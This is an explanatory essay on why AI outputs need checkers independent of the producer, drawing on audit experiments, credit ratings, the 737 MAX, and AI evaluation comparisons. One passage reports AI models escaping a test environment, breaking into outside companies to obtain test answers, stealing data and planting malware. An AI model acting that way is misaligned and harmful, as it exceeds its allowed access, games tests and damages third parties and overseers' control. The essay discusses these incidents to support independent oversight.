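# Independent checking of AI outputs: why the producer of a system should not be its only checker, and how an organisation can build the check

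## What an independent check is and what it has to be independent of

Independent checking of AI outputs means that someone other than the company behind an AI system judges whether what it produces is acceptable. The outputs can be letters, summaries, computer code, credit recommendations or actions in other software. Many organisations that use AI systems rent them from a supplier, which usually also ran the tests, wrote the documentation and decided which results to publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe this as companies "checking their own homework". They think outsiders are right to be sceptical, given how the approach has fared in other industries.

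The producer is the company that builds or supplies the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work and answers for the results. The people affected by the outputs, such as borrowers, patients or job applicants, rarely had a say in the purchase and may want different things from the system than the deployer does. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compares audit systems across industries, describes how makers of policing software attend first to the police who use it, although the communities that the police watch may expect something else. An outside auditor belongs to none of these groups and examines the system, or the organisation around it, on behalf of people who cannot do so themselves. A checker is any person, team, program or model that judges whether an output is acceptable, so any of these parties could supply one.

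An invented lender runs a customer assistant that drafts 100,000 messages a month to answer questions about repayments, send reminders and explain why applications were refused. The assistant runs on a rented language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and writes by doing so repeatedly. One of the lender's rules is that a message quoting a monthly payment must also state the annual interest rate. Each month 3,000 of the drafts, or 3%, break at least one rule, and the lender does not know it. It has only the producer's test results, on tasks that have little to do with lending, and a few complaints from customers who noticed something wrong.

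### Monitoring, audits and constraints

Monitoring means observing outputs continuously to catch changes soon after they happen. An audit is an examination at a set time against criteria fixed beforehand. The third activity is checking each output against constraints, which are written rules precise enough that two checkers would usually agree whether a given message broke them. The interest-rate rule is a constraint in this sense, but "Be fair to the customer" is too vague to be one.

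Audits need written rules too. *Conformity assessment* (2020) is the vocabulary that two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, maintain for testing, inspection and certification. It defines an audit as a way to establish how far an object meets "specified requirements". Those requirements have to exist before the audit starts, or the auditor will not know what information to collect.

None of the three activities can replace the others. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because producers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and users change their habits. Monitoring covers the time between audits. But the lender could not learn from monitoring the drafts whether the producer tested last month's update before releasing it. To find that out, an auditor has to ask for records and interview people.

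Where an audit takes place also matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers audits at the companies that develop the most capable models and leaves out companies that only deploy them. The paper accepts that somebody has to assess particular deployments as well. The lender could have an excellent report on the producer's safety practices and still have 3,000 faulty drafts a month.

Measurement means finding out how often outputs are wrong, while control means stopping or changing the wrong ones. An organisation can easily buy one believing it has bought the other. If the lender's staff read a few hundred randomly chosen drafts each month, they would get a fair idea of the violation rate, which is the share of outputs that break a constraint, but they would leave nearly all the faulty drafts unchanged. A gate is a check at run time that can block, change or hold an output before it takes effect.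 It checks every draft, but the number it blocks is not the violation rate, because it lets some bad drafts through and stops some good ones.

The same component can do both jobs. SE-ML's *Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices for machine learning, recommends that a separate component check each output before anyone acts on it. Engineers log every result, pass or fail, and track the failure rate over time. This rate is the share of outputs the component flags, so how closely it follows the true failure rate depends on how good the component is.

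Two numbers describe how good a checker is. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it lets pass. A checker that flagged every draft would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, so neither number means much alone. Both apply to a clerk, to a few lines of code that look for an interest rate, and to an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another model's outputs.

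### Consistent, inspectable, independent

A check is consistent if the same output gets the same verdict across systems and across months. Suppose the lender tries a second supplier's model in the spring and counts fewer violations. If the staff had grown more lenient since the winter, or had graded the new drafts by the new supplier's criteria, the lower count would not show that the new model was better. Auditors use a related term, inter-rater reliability, which Brundage and colleagues define as the extent to which different auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. Consistency alone is easy to achieve, since a judge that passes every output is consistent.

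A check is inspectable if an outsider can retrace the verdict. Financial auditing has a detailed standard for this, *AS 1215*, issued by the PCAOB, the US board that oversees audits of public companies. It requires records from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job can understand what the original auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded, and can find out who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. Auditors must also keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusion, and they cannot fill gaps in the records with an oral explanation alone. Similarly, an outsider should be able to pick a draft that the lender's checker passed in March and see the text, the rule as it stood in March, the verdict, and who or what gave it, so a bare score from an LLM judge is not enough.

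A check is independent if the producer cannot decide the result. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, and distinguish it from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A tester on the producer's staff may be impartial without being independent, and independence does not prevent a reviewer from holding a grudge. Outsiders can look up who controls whom, but they mostly have to guess whether a checker is objective.

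Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, takes the demand for independence furthest. Sawaf argues that a producer judging its own model is not checking it, just as a football team officiating at its own match is not refereeing. Even a system that caught all of its own harmful responses would fall short, because nobody outside could verify that it had. Sawaf adds that vendors can remove the filters they place between model and user, and that an independent check must be open to inspection, because if the operator has to vouch for a check, the operator controls it.

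That last point seems right. Much of the rest is an argument, without measurements, about what "governance" means, and Sawaf asks for more than many deployers need. He wants a judging layer that the entity operating the AI system does not produce, host or maintain. Read literally, this would rule out the lender's own staff as well as the producer's. But a lender that wants to know its violation rate can settle for a figure that the producer could not have set.

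### Four kinds of dependence

Engineers split independence into parts well before anyone applied the idea to language models. NASA's *SWE-141*, a handbook page on the independent testing of mission software, lists three. Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in developing the software. Managerial independence means that they answer to a separate chain of command and choose their own scope, methods and schedule. Financial independence means that someone other than the developers controls their budget. For AI systems, technical independence has to cover models and data as well as people, and the source of the evidence should be a separate, fourth category. The four kinds of dependence are therefore financial, organisational, informational and technical.

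The most familiar threat to a checker's independence is money, and the hope of future work can matter as much as the current fee. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen both to audit its books and to advise it. Raji and colleagues note the common view that the fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion.

A checker is dependent through organisation when the producer can overrule or dismiss it. According to Raji and colleagues, Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to the company's product plans. The researchers had the expertise and access a checker needs, but the company could remove them.

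The need for independent access to information is easier to overlook. A checker can have no financial conflict of interest and a secure job, yet still see only what someone chose to show. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of monitoring by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose audits missed several major violations, partly because managers at the audited sites had screened the documents and interviews beforehand. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state an assurance level, meaning how much the auditors verified for themselves and how much they took on trust.

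The fourth kind, technique, concerns whether the checker shares the producer's model or data. SE-ML advises that a verifier share no code, runtime dependencies or weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) with the model it checks. Otherwise one corrupted update or hostile input can disable both. If the lender graded its drafts with the same rented model that wrote them, the grader could well repeat the writer's misreading of the interest-rate rule. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own model's outputs higher than other judges do, is a separate problem. This argument for separation is engineering reasoning, and how much two models' errors overlap has to be measured.

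Sawaf treats organisational and technical dependence almost as a single defect, since a producer's internal oversight tends to run on the same computers and under the same management as the model. The two need separate remedies. Giving the judge a new owner doesn't change the weights it shares with the model, and switching to another supplier's model achieves little if the producer can still turn the judge off.

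When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, it had almost no financial dependence on OpenAI but depended on it in other ways. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, is funded by donations. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies including OpenAI give it access to models and free use of them. But METR relied on OpenAI for information. OpenAI supplied the model, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and written answers to a questionnaire, all under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the published report.

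METR had an informal understanding that this review would look only for confidential material, and the review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone. It was also free to publish anything based solely on public information. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The findings may well be sound, but the check was not fully independent by the definition above, because OpenAI could veto part of the result, even if it never did.

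### First-, second- and third-party checks

The standards bodies ISO and IEC classify checks by who carries them out. A first-party check is one by the organisation that provides the object being checked, or that is itself the object. A second-party check is one by someone with a user's interest in the object, typically a buyer. A third-party check is one by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. An outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control still performs a first-party check.

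Whether a test is first-party or second-party depends on what is being tested. For the rented model, the producer's tests are first-party and the lender's are second-party. If a regulator asks about the whole customer assistant, the lender is the provider, so its own tests are first-party.

Writers on AI do not agree on these terms, and they disagree most about the most common arrangement, in which the producer hires a consultancy. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls this a second-party audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the consultancy an "external" auditor and uses "third-party" only for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. Raji and colleagues, following convention, list a human rights assessment as third-party even though Facebook itself hired the assessor. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024)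 treats access as a separate dimension and proposes the name "black box audit" for an audit by an outsider who sees no more than an ordinary customer does.

A reader can conclude very little from the phrase "third-party audit" on a producer's website without knowing who chose the auditor, who paid, who set the scope and what the auditor saw. Raji and colleagues say that if the audited company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the result may be no different in practice from a first-party audit. Four possible checks on the lender's drafts, with the rented model as the system being checked, show that a check's party label is only loosely related to how much the check depends on the producer.

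| Check | Party, in ISO/IEC's sense | Money | Organisation | Information | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The producer's own test team | First | Dependent | Dependent | Dependent | Often dependent |
| An audit firm that the producer hires, working from the producer's records | Third, unless the producer controls it | Dependent | Free, unless the producer controls it | Dependent | Free, if people do the judging |
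| An LLM judge that the lender runs on the same rented model | Second | Free | Partly dependent: the producer can change or withdraw the model | Free | Dependent |
| The lender's staff, reading drafts | Second | Free | Free | Free | Free |

The last row looks better than it is because the table covers only dependence on the producer. The lender's staff work for a company that has paid for the assistant, wants its messages to go out on time and would prefer to hear that all is well. Their manager can overrule them as easily as a producer can overrule its own testers. Bringing the check in-house removes the producer's conflict of interest but leaves a smaller one. How the lender sets up the staff's job determines whether they can offer effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

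## Evidence that it matters who does the checking

The best test of whether independent checkers reach different verdicts from dependent ones comes from outside AI. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers had a second team measure the same pollution at many of the plants, so they could compare the auditors' reports with figures close to the true levels.

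### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

These auditors were third parties, and the rules contained safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped measurements.

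The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them in the treatment group, and the other 240 kept the old arrangement. The treatment had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that firm.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks, meaning unannounced repeats of a sample of a checker's work by someone else.
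- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of the control plants, whose auditors did not know this could happen. Auditors had reported that 93% of the control plants were within the legal limit for fine particles in the air, and that 73% were in a narrow band between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

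The colleges' readings did not bunch just under the limit, as they would have if plants had cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants already met. Neither of these innocent reasons therefore explains why so many audit readings fell there. Across all pollutants, 29% of the control group's audits falsely reported a reading below the limit.

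The treatment cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors in the control group understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the treatment reduced this understatement by nearly 70%. Some false reporting remained. Treatment auditors still placed 39% of particle readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

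#### The same firms under two arrangements

Audit firms had to volunteer for the new scheme, so perhaps the more honest ones signed up. To deal with this, Duflo and colleagues repeated the analysis with auditor fixed effects, which means that they gave every audit firm its own constant in the equation:

reported result = β × treatment + firm's constant + region + year + error

Treatment is 1 for a plant in the treatment group and 0 for a control plant. If a firm is lenient everywhere, its constant absorbs the leniency. The estimate of β then comes from firms that worked in both groups (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), and it measures how differently the same firm reported under the two arrangements.

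The treatment lowered the share of readings that auditors reported as compliant by 15 percentage points without the constants and by 18 points with them. This drop therefore did not come from better firms joining the scheme. It also did not come from firms having more money to spend on good work, because a better-off firm could have spent the money at its control plants too.

The fixed-effects result is less certain for the gap between audits and back-checks, where the researchers had about 1,100 matched readings instead of 13,000. The estimated effect falls from 0.21 to 0.15 standard deviations, and chance could explain an effect of that size (p = 0.12).

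#### What the plants did, and which part of the treatment worked

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the fall, which was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of those where a plant exceeded it tenfold. An accurate report gave a plant a reason to clean up only if someone was likely to act on it. The size of the average fall also depends somewhat on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the average fall to 0.11.

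The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can accept higher pay without doing more. A small risk of a back-check may not deter a firm that wins clients by being lenient, and random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the measurements.

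Two comparisons outside the randomised design hint at the effects of individual parts of the treatment. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just when pay for accuracy began. Auditors in the control group reported more accurately after a recent back-check at one of their plants, presumably because they now expected more. Neither comparison is as strong as a separate experiment on each part would have been.

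Both groups had outside auditors, so the result does not show that outside auditors are better than inside ones. The treatment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone repeated their work. Because these changes were made together, the result supports financial and organisational independence only when combined with checks on the auditors' work. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and accuracy checks, according to 3ie, a non-profit that funded the study.

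Pollution is also easier to check than most writing, because it can be measured against a legal limit and a second team can measure the same chimney a week later. The lender's rule about interest rates is almost as easy to check, since anyone can see whether a draft includes the rate. If the lender's contract set a ceiling on the violation rate and the producer hired the firm that measured it, the Gujarat evidence would give the lender reason to distrust a long run of results just under the ceiling. With a vaguer rule, honest checkers could disagree, so the lender would find it harder to tell a biased verdict from a debatable one.

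### Credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest on a far larger scale. A rating is a judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay, and the company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Moody's, one of the largest agencies, rated $4.7 trillion of these securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. In 2006 alone, it gave its top rating to 9,029 of them.

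Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010) reports that former Moody's analysts told the commission that the pursuit of market share had led to poor ratings. Investigators for the Senate Homeland Security Committee found that the three top agencies' combined yearly revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products. They also concluded that Moody's and its rival S&P had known in 2006 that many risky mortgages were going bad. For another six months, the agencies kept giving good ratings to securities built on such loans, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*.

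These figures show a motive and a bad outcome, but not that the motive caused the outcome. An agency with no conflict of interest could also have misjudged the housing market. A better test compares agencies paid by different parties. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. An honest mistake about the economy would not produce that pattern, but closer contact with important clients might, if it gave the agency better information about them. The comparison is therefore only suggestive.

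The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do some of the safety certification on its behalf. Boeing's employees did part of this work for the 737 MAX airliner, which the FAA certified in March 2017. One of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. Investigators traced both accidents partly to MCAS, flight control software that could push the plane's nose down.

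After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They blame faulty technical assumptions, management failures at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". One assumption was that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS within four seconds. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and called the condition "catastrophic", and that Boeing withheld the result from the FAA. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company but did not tell the FAA.

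The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing's set-up did not ensure that the employees doing this work were independent enough. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, by which time it had already relied on them to approve the system. The FAA depended on Boeing, the producer, for information as well as staff.

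Yet the regulator's own independence also failed. FAA managers overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Bringing all the work back inside the FAA might not have been enough, even though the agency had legal power over Boeing and experts who saw problems.

Two crashes cannot show how much delegation raises the risk of an accident. The inspector general acknowledges that the FAA maintained an excellent safety record over the decades in which it delegated work. The case does show that a producer can hold a test result that contradicts an assumption the safety regulator is relying on. It also shows that following procedure does not always prevent this, since the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process.

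### Producers' figures and outsiders' figures for AI

Nobody has run a Gujarat-style experiment on AI systems. The nearest substitute is to compare a producer's test results for a system with an outsider's and ask why they differ. The producer may have judged its own system too generously, but the two may also have used different data, settings or definitions.

#### A model for predicting sepsis

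An older medical case shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. Epic, whose software stores patient records for many US hospitals, supplied a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's documents reported an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model. This score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

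In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the sepsis model on about 27,700 patients of the university's hospital, in which it scored 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, its sensitivity was 33%, so it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and its specificity was 83%.

The Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic and tested the model on different patients from those Epic had used to develop it. Epic also objected that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Part of the gap may therefore have causes other than a producer's bias towards its own product. But to know how many of its patients the model will miss, a hospital needs a figure measured on those patients, under a definition of sepsis its doctors accept. In 2022 Epic revised the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and recommended training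 the model on a hospital's own data before use. Outsiders had found a weakness that mattered to customers, even though they could not say exactly how much each cause contributed to the gap.

#### DeepSeek V4 in 2026

A recent comparison controls the test conditions better. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. By CAISI's figures, it was close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

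To rule out a faulty set-up, CAISI ran the model with the settings that DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It also committed to its list of benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, before seeing the results. The gap came mostly from the choice of tasks, as these results from CAISI's tests show.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
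|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity challenges | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |

DeepSeek's report did not include the last three. Opus 4.6 scored about 200 points higher on a combined scale across all of CAISI's benchmarks, which means its odds of solving a given task were roughly three times as high.

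This could have happened without DeepSeek misstating anything, because a producer can publish accurate results on tests it has chosen and still leave readers with too high an opinion of its model. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public, so producers have less chance to train on the answers or tune a model to the questions. CAISI's data do not show whether DeepSeek did either with the public tests. The model could instead be better at mathematics and science than at cybersecurity and programming.

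CAISI has an interest too, since it belongs to the US government and was comparing a Chinese model with American ones. Its choice of tasks also affects the ranking, even though it chose them in advance. But it did publish a finding in DeepSeek's favour, that the model cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI judged most comparable in price and ability. A buyer who knows which tasks matter to its business can learn more from the individual benchmark results than from either overall ranking.

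#### How often anyone can compare

Such comparisons are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers could not compare it with anyone else's. That party was not always the producer.

Where several organisations had reported scores on the same measure, the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues do not report whether producers' scores tended to be higher, and their threshold does not account for random variation, so these figures are not evidence that producers overstate their own systems' performance.

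For 180 combinations that both a producer and an outsider had reported, the producers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Outsiders supplied only about 17% of them. Without the settings, nobody can tell whether two scores differ because of the test conditions or because one side was too generous.

The reports that accompany new models seldom include independent evaluation. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight included any evaluation by a third party. Twenty-two took at least some of their comparison scores from other reports, where the test conditions may have differed. Only eight reports reran all the competing models under a single set-up.

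Two language models read the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. A program confirmed that the passages they quoted existed, but no person checked the readings, and LLM judges have biases, so the count of eight could be somewhat off. The count also understates outside testing, because anyone can test an open-weight model after its release. A buyer who reads only the producer's report will usually miss the results of those later tests.

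### Objections to independent checking

#### Producers know their systems and want to keep their customers

A producer can inspect the training data, compare versions and trace a fault to its cause, while a customer sees only the outputs. The FAA's trouble with MCAS shows what happens when an overseer knows much less than the company it oversees. This is a good reason to keep the producer's tests and demand their results rather than rely on outsiders alone. It is not a reason to drop outside checks, because the lender can read the producer's documents and still grade its own drafts.

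Producers also have reason to find the faults that their customers would notice, because those faults lose them business. This weakens the case for independent checking where failures are obvious, as they would be if the assistant stopped working every afternoon. But producers have less reason to look for faults that customers do not notice. The lender does not know about most of its 3,000 faulty drafts, and neither do many of the borrowers who receive them, since a person who has never seen the interest rate may not realise that it is missing.

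Reputation helps a little. In related work, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. But auditors in the control group still falsely reported compliance in 29% of audits. Boeing also had a great deal to lose from a crash, because the MAX was its best-selling jet, but the simulator result did not reach the regulator.

#### AI companies have disclosed serious failures themselves

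In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a closed test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw. They had then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. In one case they stole data and in another they planted malware. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) recount both episodes in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* and credit the companies for disclosing them.

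These disclosures show that producers sometimes report bad news about their own systems. They also support the point about knowledge, since Anthropic had the records that revealed the break-ins. But it searched them only after OpenAI's announcement, and nobody detected the incidents when they happened. The public cannot tell from two disclosures how many incidents companies have missed or kept quiet. An auditor with access to the records could at least check whether anyone had searched them.

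Freedman and Hadfield go further and write that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents if the companies had stayed silent. That seems too strong for the OpenAI case, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity on its own. A victim has reason to look for a break-in and does not need the producer's permission to do so, though it may never learn which model was responsible. Voluntary disclosure is useful, but it is a weak reason to do without outside checks.

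#### Outside checkers may know less

Freedman and Hadfield concede that most expertise in the safety of the most advanced AI systems is inside the companies that build them. This is the most direct objection to independence itself. If only the producer's engineers can understand a certain risk, outsiders will judge it more independently but less well. US bank regulators similarly hold that the rigour of a review matters more than its place in the organisation.

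How much the objection matters depends on the question. The producer's staff may well be the best experts available on how a new model might evade its safeguards. But the lender needs to know whether its messages follow lending rules. Its compliance staff probably know more about that than anyone at the producer, and they can spot a missing interest rate without seeing inside the model.

In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the back-checks were independent, and they had experience from regularly auditing the state's most polluting plants. The FAA's engineers also had the relevant expertise, but it had no effect when their managers overruled them. More training would not have helped the engineers, who needed managers unable to set aside their findings to please the manufacturer.

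#### Firms that sell checking have an interest too

Independent checking is a business, and some of its advocates stand to gain from it. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, and he and Hadfield support a bill that would create a market for licensed verifiers. Several contributors to Brundage and colleagues' proposal for outside audits work for organisations that test or certify products. Their arguments may still be right, but a buyer should treat their estimates of how much auditing the world needs with the same caution as any supplier's estimates.

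A checking firm's commercial interests can bias its verdict in either direction. A firm that depends on the producer for its next contract gains from being lenient. If it instead sells further tests or repairs to worried deployers, it gains from finding problems and could frighten the lender with a long list of trivial ones. The lender would encourage such lists if it judged its checkers by how many faults they reported.

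This objection is a reason not to assume that outside checkers are independent, but it is no reason to go back to the producer's own tests, because the conflict of interest there is at least as strong. The rating agencies were outside firms selling checks, and so were the control group's auditors in Gujarat. The remedy that worked in Gujarat included having someone else repeat part of the auditors' work. The rules barred the engineering colleges that did this from auditing those plants themselves, so they had no future contracts there to protect. Even so, Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might fade over a longer period if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

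## Setting up the checking function: mandate, reporting line and power to stop

An organisation needs to know which AI systems it has before it can decide who should check them. The lender knows about its customer assistant because it signed a contract for it, but it may not know that a clerk in collections pastes borrowers' letters into a personal chatbot account, or that an update to the payroll software added a feature that writes summaries.

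### Listing the uses

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues for an inventory that covers browser extensions, personal accounts on work devices and consumer versions of AI tools. A ban on unapproved tools does not replace the inventory, because somebody still has to check whether staff obey the ban. The lender could ask each department which tools it uses and compare the answers with purchase records, expense claims and network logs.

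In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, issued a framework for its examiners that describes what such an inventory might hold. It appears in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's current term for all AI. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may record what a system is and is not for, who may run it, which data it may reach, what it may do, and when someone should review or suspend it. Each entry also needs a named owner.

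Each entry should cover a single use rather than a whole product. The lender's assistant has at least three uses: answering repayment questions, sending reminders and explaining refusals. A wrong explanation of a refusal may lead an applicant to give up on a loan that another lender would have granted, while a clumsy reminder does little damage. With separate entries, the lender can check the explanations more closely and, if necessary, stop them without stopping the reminders.

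### Ranking them by what an error costs

Suppose the lender also has a tool that summarises internal meetings. People who attended the meeting read the summary and can usually correct a mistake in a few minutes. The staff times in this comparison are invented, like the rest of the example.

| | Customer assistant | Meeting summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs a month | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Share with an error | 3% | 5% |
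| Outputs with an error | 3,000 | 100 |
| Who receives them | Borrowers and applicants | Staff who attended |
| Time to put one error right | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time to put all of them right | 1,500 hours | About 8 hours |

The summaries have a higher error rate than the assistant but should rank far below it. The lender does not yet know either rate and would have to start with guesses, but the ranking hardly depends on them. If only 0.1% of the assistant's messages were faulty, correcting them would still take 50 hours. These hours also exclude the harm to borrowers, some of whom may pay for years for a loan whose interest rate they never saw.

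Suppose head office orders every department to have someone read 400 outputs a month from each AI tool. At three minutes each, this takes 20 hours per tool. Readers of the meeting summaries would see a fifth of them and find about 20 errors, which saves colleagues less than two hours. Readers of the assistant's drafts would find only about 12 faulty ones, but the lender would learn that the assistant's violation rate is probably near 3%.

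Uniform rules can also lead staff to use AI unofficially. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, warns that heavy controls on simple AI agents (systems that take actions in other software) slow people down and encourage them to build their own tools without approval. The same controls may be too light for agents that act on their own. Gartner also predicts that governance failures will lead 40% of enterprises to demote or shut down autonomous agents by 2027. Gartner sells advice on this problem, which is a reason to treat its forecast with caution, but it is plausible that heavy controls encourage unofficial use. A clerk who has to fill in a long form to get a meeting summary may go back to using a personal chatbot account.

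A system's technical sophistication is a poor guide to its rank. The OCC gives an example in which a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes separate scores for impact, from 1 to 10, and autonomy, from 1 to 5. A tool that only retrieves information scores 1 for impact, one whose recommendations inform an important human decision scores 5, and one that can change a credit-decision system without confirmation scores 10. The lender's assistant falls between 5 and 10 for impact because it cannot grant or refuse a loan, but borrowers receive most of its messages before any employee has read them. Its autonomy score would be about 4, the level at which staff see exceptions but do not review routine actions.

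Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their wider scheme in a simulation of 17 agents, which cannot show whether the scores predict real harm. Their sign-off rule is still worth copying. The business owner proposes the impact score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign it. Without the second signature, the business owner, who wants the lightest checks, would decide how risky the system is.

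A low rank may need to change if the outputs are put to a new use. If the lender began using meeting summaries as evidence in disciplinary cases, an error could lead to someone losing their job. The lender can therefore leave the summaries almost unchecked as long as their inventory entry lists the changes that would require a new ranking.

### Who checks what: the three lines

Many large organisations divide oversight among three groups, known as the three lines. The operating unit runs the system, is responsible for its results and does the everyday checks. A risk function sets requirements, tests the system independently and challenges the operating unit. Internal audit examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

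At the lender, the customer service department is the first line. It can follow up complaints and fix faulty instructions to the assistant, but it could not approve every message by hand. At one minute each, that would take nearly 1,700 hours a month, or the full-time work of about ten people, and Gartner warns that human approval tends to degrade under time pressure. A checker in the risk function draws a separate sample of drafts and grades them against the constraints. Once a year, internal audit reviews whether the checker drew the sample properly, whether anyone acted on the findings, and whether the inventory is complete.

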